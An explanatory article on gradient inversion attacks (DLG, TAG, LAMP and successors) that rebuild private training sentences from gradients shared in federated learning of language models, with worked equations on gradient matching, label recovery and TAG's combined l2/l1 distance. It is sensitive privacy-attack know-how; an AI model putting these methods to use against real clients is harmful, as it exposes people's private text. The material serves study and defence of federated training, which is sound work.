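# Deep gradient leakage and the TAG attack: recovering training text from shared gradients

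## What is shared in joint training, and who can read it

Deep gradient leakage is the reconstruction of private training data from the gradients that several parties exchange while they train a machine-learning model together. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model weight, each giving the rate at which the training loss (the model's error on the current examples) changes as that weight changes. Hospitals that may not pool patient records can still train a common model by exchanging gradients, and people long assumed that this was safe. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that it was not, using an attack called DLG. Given a model and one gradient, the attack rebuilt small photographs almost pixel for pixel and a few English sentences almost word for word. *TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea systematically to transformers, the family that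 includes nearly all current language models, and measured how much of the text was recovered.

### One round of training

Federated learning trains one model across many parties, who keep their data and send only gradients or weight changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind. What people type on a phone is excellent material for training a keyboard's word prediction, but it includes passwords and messages, so it is poorly suited to storage in a company's data centre.

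At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients (the phones, or the hospitals) at random and sends them the current weights, wₜ. Client k runs its private examples through the model, compares the outputs with the right answers, and computes gₖ, the gradient of its average loss. It sends gₖ back and keeps the examples. The server averages what it receives, counting each client in proportion to its share nₖ/n of all the examples, and moves the weights one step against the average:

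wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The server sends out the new weights, and the next round begins. McMahan and colleagues call this scheme FedSGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network.

Sending one gradient per round is wasteful when the upload link is the bottleneck. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, a client takes a gradient step on each small batch of its data and returns only the final weights. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with this method.

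The two schemes reveal similar information to someone reading the traffic. A client that takes a single step returns wₜ − ηgₖ, and anyone who knows wₜ and η can recover gₖ by subtraction. After several steps, the subtraction gives a sum of several gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. But engineers usually fine-tune language models with very small learning rates, so the weights hardly move between steps. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022), a later attack on text, recovered about as much from four local steps on one sentence each as from a single gradient over four sentences.

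McMahan and colleagues considered privacy and argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it still allows an update to contain all the information in the raw data. The second depends on the model. They noted in a footnote that if the inputs are simple word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient "reveal exactly which words the user has entered on the device".

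### The honest-but-curious observer

Most work on text assumes an honest-but-curious observer, someone who follows the training protocol but tries to learn private data from what is exchanged during training. The observer can be the server or an eavesdropper on the connection between server and client. In systems without a server, the machines pass gradients directly to one another, and Zhu and colleagues point out that any participant can attack its neighbours.

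In *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) assume that such an observer knows the model's architecture and has the client's gradient, the current weights, the vocabulary and the table of word vectors at any round of training. A server already has this information because it distributes the model and collects the gradients.

Some attacks need more than that. Balunović and colleagues assume the attacker knows each sentence's label (whether a film review is positive, for example), because with two classes an attacker can try both. They treat sentence lengths the same way. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, object that this stops working as the batch grows. The objection is reasonable, since sixteen sentences with two possible labels each already give 65,536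 combinations. People who design defences still have a reason to grant the assumption. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) gives the attacker this extra knowledge so as not to overstate how well the defence works.

It also matters whether the observer sees one client's gradient or only an average over many. In the survey *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), a passive adversary sees only the aggregated or averaged gradient, whereas DLG and TAG start from a single participant's gradient. Feng and colleagues treat m clients with b examples each as equivalent to one client with a batch size of m × b, where batch size is the number of training examples whose gradients are averaged before sharing. So an attacker who sees only the average over ten clients with four sentences each has the same problem as one who sees the gradient of a single client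 with forty.

A malicious server can alter the model it sends out so that the gradient comes back with the private text in an easily readable form. In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) recovered all tokens and most of their positions from updates covering several thousand tokens, when passive attacks had managed only single sequences of fewer than 25. They argue that client software can check the architecture and the protocol, but the weights change every round anyway, and a server could send corrupted weights once and then go back to normal. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) counter that clients who audit the model may notice, and Feng and colleagues note that Fowl's team did not test the attack against any active detection. This dispute does not affect DLG and TAG, because they assume an observer who changes nothing.

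The distinction between the two kinds of attacker is less clear than it sounds. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) says that cryptographers use "honest-but-curious" for a party that is restricted in which messages it may send but free to choose the values inside them. A participant who submits gradients from an extra training task to make the shared model leak more would still qualify as honest-but-curious.

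Other attacks extract memorised text from a finished model by prompting it until it outputs passages from its training data, which requires no gradient. Gupta and colleagues stress that these attacks recover a small part of a large corpus, while a gradient attack tries to recover every training batch. Gradient leakage also does not require the model to have memorised anything. Zhu and colleagues ran all their experiments on untrained models with random weights.

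### From text to numbers

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token with a vector called a token embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. It then adds a position embedding, a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the sequence. Without the position embedding, the model would have no direct record of word order.

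The sums go through a stack of attention layers. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, turns the scores into proportions, and gives each token a mix of the values in those proportions. In an encoder such as BERT, the mix includes values from the whole sentence, while in a decoder such as GPT-2 it includes only those of the token itself and the tokens before it.

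BERT, which Google released in 2018, is still the usual target of these attacks. Its base version has 12 layers and 110 million weights, with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers each. In a typical experiment, the client fine-tunes it to classify short sentences, such as those in CoLA, a collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or not. Most CoLA sentences have five to nine words. A client who trains on one of them therefore sends 110 million numbers that all derive from a few words, which gives an attacker a lot of information about those words. Researchers also test newer attacks on newer models, and Kalikman and colleagues include two from Google's Gemma family.

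### Reading the words off the embedding table

The simplest leak requires no optimisation at all. When a client trains on a sentence, the model looks up only the rows of the embedding table that belong to tokens in that sentence. The loss does not depend on the other rows, so their gradient is zero. In symbols, let eᵥ be the row for token v, and xᵢ the vector that enters the first layer at position i. Then

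∂L/∂eᵥ = Σ ∂L/∂xᵢ

where the sum runs over the positions at which v occurs. If v occurs nowhere, the sum is empty. An observer who goes through BERT's 30,522 rows and notes the non-zero ones has a list of the words in the batch.

Melis and colleagues demonstrated this on a small recurrent network, an older design whose embedding table works in the same way. They trained it on Yelp reviews of doctors and tested whether an attacker who already had a particular review could tell if it was in the client's data. The attacker answered yes whenever some batch's word list contained every word of the review. This method never missed a review that was there, but false alarms increased with batch size because a longer word list is more likely to contain all the words of an absent review. The share of yes answers that were correct fell from 92% with 32 reviews per batch to 62% with 512. A classifier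 that the attacker had trained on other reviews could also use the word lists to identify almost perfectly which kind of specialist the patients had seen. For example, "pregnancy" and "ultrasound" pointed to an obstetrician.

Word counts leak too. A token that occurs more often tends to get a larger gradient, and Fowl and colleagues estimated token frequencies with more than 99% accuracy in models whose last layer has a separate bias term for each vocabulary entry. Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same table to read tokens and to predict them. Prediction assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so every row of the table receives some gradient. The rows for words in the text still have noticeably larger gradients, and Fowl and colleagues used a simple cut-off to identify those words with 93.1% accuracy on GPT-2.

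The position table's gradient leaks information in the same way. Gupta and colleagues count its non-zero rows to find the length of the longest sentence in the batch.

All of this requires the client to train the embeddings, because freezing them removes these rows from the gradient. Even then, the observer gets the words without their order, which is why Zhu and colleagues call this kind of leak "shallow". Nine different tokens have 362,880 possible orders, and with a batch of several sentences the observer must also work out which sentence each word belongs to.

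### Scoring a recovered sentence

Researchers mostly score these attacks with ROUGE, a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin devised in 2004 for automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap between recovered and true text in single tokens, and ROUGE-2 the overlap in adjacent pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Balunović and colleagues report F-scores, which combine the share of the true text that the attacker found with the share of the attacker's output that is correct. Deng and colleagues add the Recover Rate, the highest share of the true tokens recovered during a run. A real attacker has no true text to compare with, so could not tell when a run reached that peak. On one nine-token sentence from CoLA, TAG recovered two tokens after 20 iterations (22.22%), seven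 after 50 (77.78%) and eight after 200 (88.89%).

Suppose the private sentence is "my sister starts treatment on monday". Two imperfect recoveries score as follows.

| Recovered text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| monday treatment my sister on starts | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| my sister starts treatment on friday | 83 | 80 | 83 |

The first line contains all six words, so it scores 100 on ROUGE-1. Only one of the true sentence's five adjacent word pairs, "my sister", appears in it. The longest subsequence in the right order has three words ("my sister starts", for instance), half the sentence. The second line gets only one word wrong, the date. It scores lower on ROUGE-1 but much higher on the other two measures, and most people would say it reveals more. None of the measures gives extra weight to sensitive words. Comparing text with images, Deng and colleagues note that a slightly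 wrong pixel does no harm to a picture, but a small error in a token's number usually produces an unrelated word.

Any ordering of the six words, including the bare list from the embedding table, scores 100 on ROUGE-1. In the benchmark setting that Feng and colleagues adopt from DLG, TAG and LAMP, the embeddings are trainable and the attacker can see their gradients, but by convention does not read the words from them. A high ROUGE-1 score in this setting shows that an attack found words the attacker could have read directly from those gradients. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are needed to tell whether the attack recovered any sentences.

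## Gradient matching: how dummy data is turned into the private data

The gradient of the embedding table gives an attacker a list of words. To recover the sentence, the attacker needs the rest of the gradient, which comes from the layers that process those words in context. In a very simple model, one division recovers the input. For deep networks, DLG searches for the input instead. The attacker makes up some data, called dummy data, computes the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the data until that gradient is close to the one the client sent. This process is called gradient matching.

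### Undoing a gradient by hand

Take a model with a single linear layer. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds a bias, so its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Let the error e be the output minus the target, and let the loss be half the squared error. Then

∂L/∂w = e·x and ∂L/∂b = e

The weight gradient is the input scaled by the error, and the bias gradient is the error itself. If the private input is (2, −1) and the error is 0.5, the client sends (1, −0.5) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the private input.

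*R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) credits the general form of this result to Phong and colleagues. In a layer with many outputs, each output gives a separate copy of the input, so an attacker with noisy gradients can average the copies. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) shows that the division works for a fully connected layer with a bias anywhere in a network, provided the gradient is nonzero for at least one of the layer's outputs.

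Without the bias, the client sends only the weight gradient, (1, −0.5), and the attacker has no bias gradient to divide it by. The input (2, −1) with an error of 0.5 produces this gradient, but so does (4, −2) with an error of 0.25. Multiplying the input by any other nonzero number and dividing the error by the same number also leaves the gradient unchanged, so the attacker learns the proportions of the input but not its size.

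Knowing the weights and the target narrows down the possible inputs, though not always to one. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.25 and the target is 0.25. The input (2, −1) gives an output of 0.75 and an error of 0.5. The input (−4/3, 2/3) gives an output of −0.5 and an error of −0.75. Multiplying each input by its error gives the same gradient, (1, −0.5). Zhu and Blaschko found such pairs in deeper image classifiers and call the second input "twin data". In their example, the twin was a scaled-down copy of the private image, and DLG converged to it when started nearby.

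The division also fails when gradients are averaged over several examples. If we restore the bias and add a second private example, (0, 3), also with an error of 0.5, the averaged gradient is (0.5, 0.5) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing gives (1, 1), which is neither example. As *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) explains, an attacker who divides the gradients of a batch gets a combination of the inputs. A transformer has this problem even with a single sentence, because it applies the same weights to every token and the gradient sums the contributions of all the tokens.

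### The DLG search

DLG proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′ at random from a normal distribution.
2. Run x′ through the model with the same weights W that the client used, compute the loss against y′, and compute the gradient g′ of that loss with respect to the weights.
3. Compute the squared l2 distance to the observed gradient g, which is D = ‖g′ − g‖².
4. Move x′ and y′ a small step in the direction that reduces D.
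5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of iterations.

Gradient matching reverses ordinary training by keeping the weights fixed and changing the dummy data to minimise the distance between its gradient and the shared one. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* still defines gradient inversion by this minimisation, but does not specify the distance measure. TAG, for example, keeps the procedure but replaces the squared l2 distance used in deep gradient leakage with a mix of l2 and l1.

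To illustrate one step, we return to the one-layer model with weights 0.5 and 0.25. The bias is zero, but the client trains it too, and we assume the attacker knows the target, 0.25. The attacker starts from the dummy input (1, 0). The output is 0.5 and the error is 0.25, so the dummy gradient is (0.25, 0) for the weights and 0.25 for the bias. Subtracting this from the observed gradient leaves a residual of (0.75, −0.5, 0.25), and D is 0.875. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the dummy input to about (1.14, 0.03) and reduces D to 0.69.

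The second number has moved away from its true value of −1. It reverses direction at the third step, and the search then approaches (2, −1). So the distance can fall even while part of the dummy data becomes less accurate.

### Why the search needs second derivatives

To take step 4, the attacker must know how D changes when x′ changes. D depends on x′ only through g′, and g′ is already a derivative. The attacker therefore needs the derivative of a derivative:

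∂D/∂x′ = 2 (∂²ℓ/∂x′∂W)(g′ − g)

For BERT and a nine-token sentence, the matrix of second derivatives would have 6,912 rows (nine vectors of 768 numbers) and 110 million columns. Software such as PyTorch avoids building this matrix by differentiating through the gradient calculation, which directly gives the product of the matrix and the difference between the dummy and private gradients.

Gradient matching works only if the model is smooth enough to differentiate twice. Many image networks use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a kink at zero and no curvature anywhere else. In the image networks they attacked, Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth sigmoid function and removed the strides, which make a layer skip pixels. These changes make the networks easier to attack than the ones people normally train.

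Their choice of optimiser, L-BFGS, made the problem worse. Geiping and colleagues point out that L-BFGS brings in third derivatives because it estimates the curvature of D from recent steps, and they used Adam, a standard optimiser that needs only the slope. On a trained image network, switching their attack from Adam to L-BFGS cut the quality of the recovered pictures from 20.1 to 5.1 decibels (higher is better). Later attacks on text mostly use Adam or a close relative. The difficulty is also milder for text because BERT has a smooth activation function.

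### From vectors back to words

The search changes the dummy data in small steps, which is possible with pixel values but not with token IDs. For this reason, *SOMP* (2026) describes the early image attacks as not directly transferable to text.

Zhu and colleagues run the search on embeddings because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. For a nine-token sentence, the dummy input is nine vectors that the search can move anywhere in the embedding space. When the search ends, the attacker finds the row of the embedding table closest to each vector and reads off the corresponding token.

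"Closest" can mean the shortest straight-line distance or the smallest angle. LAMP and TIGER both use the angle, because Balunović and colleagues saw the dummy vectors grow steadily longer during the search while developing LAMP. They believe the dot products in attention make the search optimize each vector's direction more than its length. For example, suppose the true embedding is (1, 0.4) and the search returns (3, 1.2), which has the right direction but is three times too long. If the table also contains (2, −0.5), that row is nearer in a straight line, so an attacker using distance would pick the wrong word, while one using the angle would pick the true row, where the angle is zero.

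LAMP also adds a penalty that keeps the average length of the dummy vectors near that of the vocabulary's embedding vectors. When Balunović and colleagues removed the penalty, ROUGE-2 on CoLA fell from 51.9 to 38.0.

### The test on three sentences

Zhu and colleagues tested DLG on text using BERT and masked language modelling, the task Google used to pretrain BERT. The client hides 15% of the words in a sentence and the model predicts them. The model's weights were random, and the search ran for 100 iterations with the L-BFGS optimiser. The private data were three sentences from the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

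The dummy text began as a random string of word fragments. After 20 iterations, one sentence still ended with "child care will be glare". After 30, it correctly ended with "child care will be available", and the other two sentences were also nearly complete. The words were in the right order, and the remaining differences were mostly in capitalization and how BERT splits words. For example, "tutorials" came back in two pieces.

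This shows that the attack can work, but it is very little evidence of how often it does. A method that succeeds on only 40% of sentences would still recover three out of three randomly drawn sentences about once in sixteen tries, and Zhu and colleagues selected theirs. They report no score for text and no failures. Deng and colleagues gave this lack of numbers as a main reason for their own study.

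The setting also favoured the attacker. Balunović and colleagues note that the masked-word task gives an attacker strictly more information than training a classifier does. That is plausible, since the labels in the masked-word task are words of the private sentence, while the label of a film review is one of two values. When Balunović and colleagues ran DLG on 100 CoLA sentences, with a pretrained BERT and the classification task, its ROUGE-2 was 7.7, which means most of the word order was lost.

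### Finding the label

The gradient depends on the label as well as the input, so an attacker needs both. DLG treats the label as more dummy data. It starts with a random number for each class, converts these numbers to probabilities, and adjusts the numbers along with the input. The label it recovers is often wrong. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) ran DLG 1,000 times on each of three image collections. DLG found the right label in 89.9% of runs on handwritten digits, 83.3% on photographs in 100 classes and 79.1% on the faces of 5,749 people.

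Their method, iDLG, reads the label from the last layer without any search. A classifier computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, −log of the probability of the correct class c, the gradient with respect to score i is

gᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i = c, and gᵢ = pᵢ otherwise

All the probabilities lie between zero and one, so only the correct class has a negative entry. If a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the entries are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

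The client does not send these entries, but it does send the gradient of the last layer's weights. The row for class i in that gradient is gᵢ times a, where a is the vector that enters the last layer. Every row uses the same a, so the row for the correct class points in the opposite direction to all the others. Identifying the label from this difference gave the correct answer in all of Zhao's runs. Knowing the label also made the rest of the search easier. In one example with an image of a face, iDLG needed 90 iterations to reach a result that took DLG 200.

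Most tests on text have only two classes, and comparing rows can't identify the correct class in that case because the two rows are exact opposites. If all the numbers in a were positive, the attacker could use the sign of the row, but the inputs to BERT's classifier can be positive or negative. The attacker can instead use the gradient of the last layer's bias, which is gᵢ itself and is negative only for the correct class.

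Zhao and colleagues say that their method needs a separate gradient for each example. In a batch, the gradient entry for a class is the average probability the model gave it, minus the share of examples with that label. This value can be positive even when the label is present, and it cannot be used to match labels to sentences. LAMP assumes the labels are known or tries each combination in turn. TAG and GRAB, Feng and colleagues' attack, follow DLG in optimising a dummy label. TIGER needs no labels because it does not match the whole gradient.

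### Several examples in one gradient

When a client averages the gradients of a batch, the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. If the private sentences are A and B, the dummy batches (A, B) and (B, A) therefore give the same gradient, and both have distance zero from the shared gradient. N different examples have N! such orderings, which is 24 for a batch of four and 40,320 for a batch of eight.

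The order of the recovered sentences doesn't matter to an attacker, since every order contains the same private text. Kalikman and colleagues score a recovered batch by pairing each recovered sentence with a different original to give the highest total score. But the ambiguity can hinder the search, because each dummy sentence starts about as close to A as to B. The search can pull each one towards both originals, and a vector halfway between two words usually matches neither.

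Zhu and colleagues found that plain DLG became too slow on batches and suggested this as the reason. They instead updated one example per iteration, in turn, and left the others unchanged. They report fast and stable convergence with this method on batches of up to eight small images, but they did not test it on text.

Known labels remove some of the orderings. Geiping and colleagues put only images with different labels in each small batch, so that every dummy image had one possible counterpart. With only two classes, any batch of more than two sentences must repeat a label. If a batch has two positive and two negative sentences, an attacker who knows the labels still faces four equivalent orderings. Word order within a sentence does change the gradient, because position embeddings make "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" different inputs.

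### From a matching gradient to the private text

When the distance is small, the attacker concludes that the dummy data is the private data. That conclusion needs four premises.

- The attacker has the exact gradient and can repeat the client's calculation.
- Few realistic inputs produce that gradient.
- The search finds data whose gradient comes close to it.
- An embedding near the true one decodes to the true token.

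The main obstacle to an exact match is dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units, often a tenth, at each step. The attacker does not know which units were off, so even the true sentence gives a different gradient in the attacker's copy of the model from the one the client sent. Feng and colleagues checked the code for DLG, TAG and LAMP and found that dropout was off in the experiments. They switched it on, froze the embeddings, and attacked a batch of two CoLA sentences. For "mary is shorter than five feet", DLG returned "broken.meries youth area finals". GRAB recovered that sentence completely by also optimising the pattern of switched-off units.

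An inexact gradient makes the attack harder but not impossible. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues showed in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) that DLG's squared l2 distance is the right one to minimise if the observed gradient contains Gaussian noise and all inputs are equally likely beforehand. A client that deliberately adds Gaussian noise to its gradient meets the first condition, but dropout does not.

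It is less clear whether few inputs share a gradient. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, write that the mapping from an image to its gradient is "far from being injective in general", meaning that different images can have the same gradient. Comparing the number of gradient entries with the number of unknowns can mislead, even though BERT's gradient has far more entries than a short sentence has unknowns. In Zhu and Blaschko's tests, it could still be impossible to recover the image from a bigger network with many more weights, because the layer nearest the image supplied too few independent equations and the extra ones from later layers did not make up for it.

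Training can also remove information about the private data from the gradient. If a model has learned several examples perfectly, all of them have a gradient of zero, and no attacker can use the gradient to tell them apart. Geiping and colleagues add that gradients in practice are rarely exactly zero.

The restriction to realistic inputs in this premise helps the attacker a good deal with text. A scaled-down twin of a photograph is still a picture, only fainter, but a scaled-down set of embeddings is not a sentence, because its vectors are not in the vocabulary. DLG doesn't use this fact during the search. It treats all inputs as equally likely, so if a random string of words and an English sentence fit the gradient equally well, it does not favor the sentence.

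The search often fails. D is non-convex, and the result depends heavily on where the search starts. Geiping and colleagues gave the DLG approach 16 restarts per image. It scored 46 decibels on a small untrained network like the one in the original study, but failed completely on a trained network of a more modern design, scoring 7. Running longer does not seem to help with text. When Feng and colleagues extended DLG, TAG and LAMP to 10,000 steps, the attacks got stuck after roughly 2,000 to 2,500, the number they normally run for. GRAB begins with 2,000 random candidates and keeps the one with the smallest distance. Kalikman and colleagues consider that matching full gradients takes too much computation and is too unstable for modern models, so TIGER minimises a different quantity. It still needs many random starts, 500 by default.

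An attacker can tell that a search has failed when the distance between the dummy gradient and the shared gradient stays large. If the shared gradient is exact, the correct data brings this distance to zero. Dropout or noise leaves some distance even for the correct data, which makes a near miss harder to tell from a success.

Decoding happens after the search, so nothing in D pulls a vector towards any particular row of the embedding table. A vector can end up between two word embeddings, and the nearer word may be wrong. The attacker can check the decoded text by running it through the model and comparing the new gradient with the observed one, as GRAB does when it chooses between two versions of a recovered text. If the observed gradient is exact and the decoded sentence is the true one, the distance drops to zero, apart from rounding, and the attacker knows the text is right without having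 seen the original. If a few words are wrong, the attacker can tell from the distance that the text contains errors, but not which words to change.

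## The combined l2 and l1 distance: what the extra term does

DLG uses the squared l2 distance to measure how far the dummy gradient is from the observed one. TAG runs nearly the same search but adds a term for the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Deng and colleagues added this term because they thought that under l2 a few large gradient entries mostly determined the search, while the many small ones had little effect.

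### TAG's algorithm

Like DLG, TAG repeatedly adjusts dummy token embeddings and a dummy label together. It runs for up to 1,000 iterations, and the embeddings can start at values drawn from a normal distribution or at constants. Deng and colleagues used a version of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.05, whereas Zhu and colleagues used L-BFGS. In an early preprint of TAG, each iteration ends by rescaling the dummy data to lie between 0 and 1, to keep the search from becoming trapped at extreme values.

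For the weights of one layer, let r be the residual, which is the observed gradient minus the dummy gradient. TAG's distance is

D = ‖r‖₂ + α‖r‖₁

where ‖r‖₂ = √(Σ rᵢ²) is the l2 distance, ‖r‖₁ = Σ |rᵢ| is the l1 distance, and alpha sets how much the l1 distance counts. Balunović and colleagues, who re-implemented TAG to compare it with LAMP, write the full distance as the sum of this expression over all layers.

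Deng and colleagues gave each layer its own alpha, decreasing from the front of the model to the back. They wanted differences in the front layers to count more because those layers are closest to the private text. This makes sense for a transformer because the first layer's weight gradients multiply error signals by the token vectors almost directly, while later layers work on vectors that attention has already mixed. Deng and colleagues call the value of alpha crucial and write that it must suit the model's weights, but they give no values.

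The paper alone is therefore not enough to re-run TAG exactly. Balunović and colleagues found no public code either, so they wrote their own and used one constant alpha for all layers. They tried values from 0.00001 to 100, and 0.01 worked best. Their results were similar to the published ones or better, so using the same alpha for every layer does not seem to have weakened the attack much.

### Why large entries dominate l2

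Deng and colleagues found that when a model's weights come from a normal distribution, most gradient entries are close to zero and a small share are much larger. The entries are less concentrated near zero when the weights come from a uniform distribution. The attack targets models with normally distributed or pretrained weights.

They also noticed that the dummy gradient is much smaller than the observed one. Early in the search, subtracting it barely changes the observed gradient, so the residual likewise has a few large entries and many tiny ones.

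If a residual has one entry of 1.0 and 100 entries of 0.01, the squares add up to 1 + 100 × 0.0001 = 1.01, and the large entry accounts for 99% of that. The absolute values add up to 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, and the large entry accounts for half.

The search itself depends on how the distance changes when each residual entry changes. By the chain rule, the slope that moves the dummy data is

∂D/∂x′ = −(∂²ℓ/∂x′∂W) ∂D/∂r

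The matrix of second derivatives is the same for every distance, and only the last factor differs. That factor contains one number per weight, which we can think of as the pull on that entry of the residual. For squared l2 the pull is 2rᵢ, for plain l2 it is rᵢ/‖r‖₂, and for l1 it is the sign of rᵢ, either +1 or −1.

| Distance | Pull on the entry of 1.0 | Pull on each entry of 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
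| Squared l2 | 2 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Plain l2 | 0.995 | 0.00995 | 100 |
| l1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain l2 + 0.01 × l1 | 1.005 | 0.01995 | 50 |

Taking the square root doesn't change the ratio, because it divides every pull by the same number. The l1 term adds the same amount to every pull. With an alpha of 0.01, this doubles the pull on the small entries but raises the pull on the large one by only 1%.

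So the extra term keeps small entries from losing their pull but doesn't limit the pull of large ones. Balunović and colleagues give the usual intuition that l1 is less sensitive to outliers, which is true of l1 alone. The Huber loss, the standard way to combine the two, does limit the pull of outliers, because it squares small residuals and takes the absolute value of large ones. Squared l2 plus l1 instead behaves like l1 for small residuals and like squared l2 for large ones.

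### Alpha in a full-sized weight matrix

With an alpha of 0.01, the l1 term is a minor correction in the example with 101 entries. It has a much larger effect in a real model, because l1 grows faster than plain l2 as the number of entries increases.

BERT's attention layers use matrices of 768 by 768, or 589,824 weights. Suppose every entry of the residual has the same size s. The l2 distance is then s × √589,824 = 768s, and the l1 distance is 589,824s, which is 768 times as large. With alpha at 0.01, the l1 term is 7.7 times the l2 term. In the feed-forward layers, whose matrices are 768 by 3,072, the l1 term is 15.4 times the l2 term.

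The ratio of the l1 term to the l2 term is highest when the residual is spread evenly over all entries. It is lowest when a single entry holds the whole residual. The l1 and l2 norms are then equal, so the l1 term is 1% of the l2 term. The two terms are equal if the residual is spread evenly over 10,000 entries, about 1.7% of the attention matrix, and is zero elsewhere.

A residual with a few large entries and many small ones falls in between. If we fill the attention matrix with copies of the 101-entry example, the l1 term is 1.5 times the l2 term. The pull on a large entry is then only 2.3 times the pull on a small one, compared with 100 times under l2 alone. If the code of Balunović and colleagues follows their formula, the l1 term probably dominates the distance they call TAG.

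For this matrix, the alpha values they tried range from nearly pure l2 to nearly pure l1. The lowest makes the l1 term less than 1% of the l2 term, and the highest makes it at least 100 times larger than the l2 term. They report no scores for l1 alone.

### Two versions of the formula

The early preprint squares the l2 term in its equation but not in its algorithm listing. The final version does not square it. Among later researchers, Balunović and colleagues leave the term unsquared, but Wu, Chen and colleagues square it in *Learning To Invert*, where they use TAG as a baseline for their own attack.

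With l2 alone and a single layer, squaring would hardly matter, because squared and plain l2 pull on the residual entries in the same proportions and Adam largely cancels differences in overall scale. Once l1 is added, squaring changes the balance between the two terms. If every residual entry doubles, plain l2 and l1 both double, so their ratio stays the same, but squared l2 quadruples. Squared l2 therefore counts for more relative to l1 when the residual is large and for less when it is small.

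With squared l2, the pull on an entry is 2rᵢ plus or minus alpha, whatever the size of the matrix. At an alpha of 0.01, the l1 part is larger only for entries below 0.005. In the attention matrix filled with copies of the 101-entry example, the pull on a large entry would be 67 times the pull on a small one, compared with 2.3 times in the plain version. An alpha tuned for one version therefore doesn't indicate the right value for the other.

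Squaring the l2 distance also gives layers with larger residuals more total pull. Under plain l2, the pulls within a layer always form a vector of length one, so every layer gets the same total pull whether its residual is tiny or huge.

### Distance zero at the private text

Squared l2, plain l2, l1 and any mixture of them are zero exactly when the attacker's gradient matches the client's in every entry. If the attacker can reproduce the client's gradient exactly, the private text has distance zero under all of them, and so does any other text that produces the same gradient. Adding the l1 term can therefore only change which way the search moves and where it gets stuck. It adds no information about the private text, so it cannot distinguish between texts that produce the same gradient.

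The l2 and l1 distances can rank two wrong guesses differently. Suppose one dummy sentence leaves a single residual entry of 1.0, and another leaves 100 entries of 0.05. Their l2 distances are 1 and 0.5, so the second is better under l2. Their l1 distances are 1 and 5, so the first is better under l1. A step that reduces one distance can therefore increase the other, and a search that gets stuck under l2 may be able to continue from the same point under l1.

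The two terms also behave differently near the answer. The squared l2 term pulls less strongly as the residual shrinks. The l1 term pulls equally hard until an entry of the residual reaches zero, then reverses direction, so a search with a fixed step size tends to jump back and forth across the target. The usual remedy is to reduce the step size over time. The best setting that Balunović and colleagues found for TAG instead kept the learning rate constant at 0.1. For LAMP with the same distance, they started at 0.01 and multiplied the rate by 0.89 every 50 steps, which cuts it about a hundredfold over 2,000 steps.

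If the client alters its gradient before sending it, the gradient of the private text is no longer at distance zero from the one the attacker receives. Wu and colleagues had to change TAG's distance function for this reason in two cases.

- In sign compression, the client sends only +1 or −1 for each entry. Even the true sentence produces ordinary numbers that differ from these. Wu and colleagues replaced the residual entry with a penalty that is zero when the dummy entry has the right sign and equals the size of the dummy entry when it doesn't.
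- In gradient pruning, the client sets some entries to zero. Matching all entries would push the dummy gradient towards zero in places where the true gradient was not zero, so they compared only the entries that the client had left in.

The sign penalty is zero at the true sentence, but it is also zero for any other dummy gradient whose entries have the same signs as the true gradient's, whatever their magnitudes. It therefore provides less information to guide the search.

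### What each distance assumes about noise

Noise gives a principled reason to prefer one distance to another. In their Bayesian study, Balunović and colleagues ask which input x is most probable once the attacker has seen a noisy gradient g. Bayes' rule gives

log p(x | g) = log p(g | x) + log p(x) + constant

The term p(x) is the probability of the input before the attacker sees anything. The term p(g | x), the probability that noise turns the true gradient of x into g, determines the distance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, log p(g | x) is −‖r‖₂²/2σ² plus a constant, so if all inputs are equally likely beforehand, the attacker should minimise DLG's squared l2 distance. For Laplacian noise of scale b, log p(g | x) is −‖r‖₁/b plus a constant, so under the same assumption the attacker should minimise the l1 distance. Laplacian noise has a sharper peak at zero than Gaussian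 noise and produces very large values more often.

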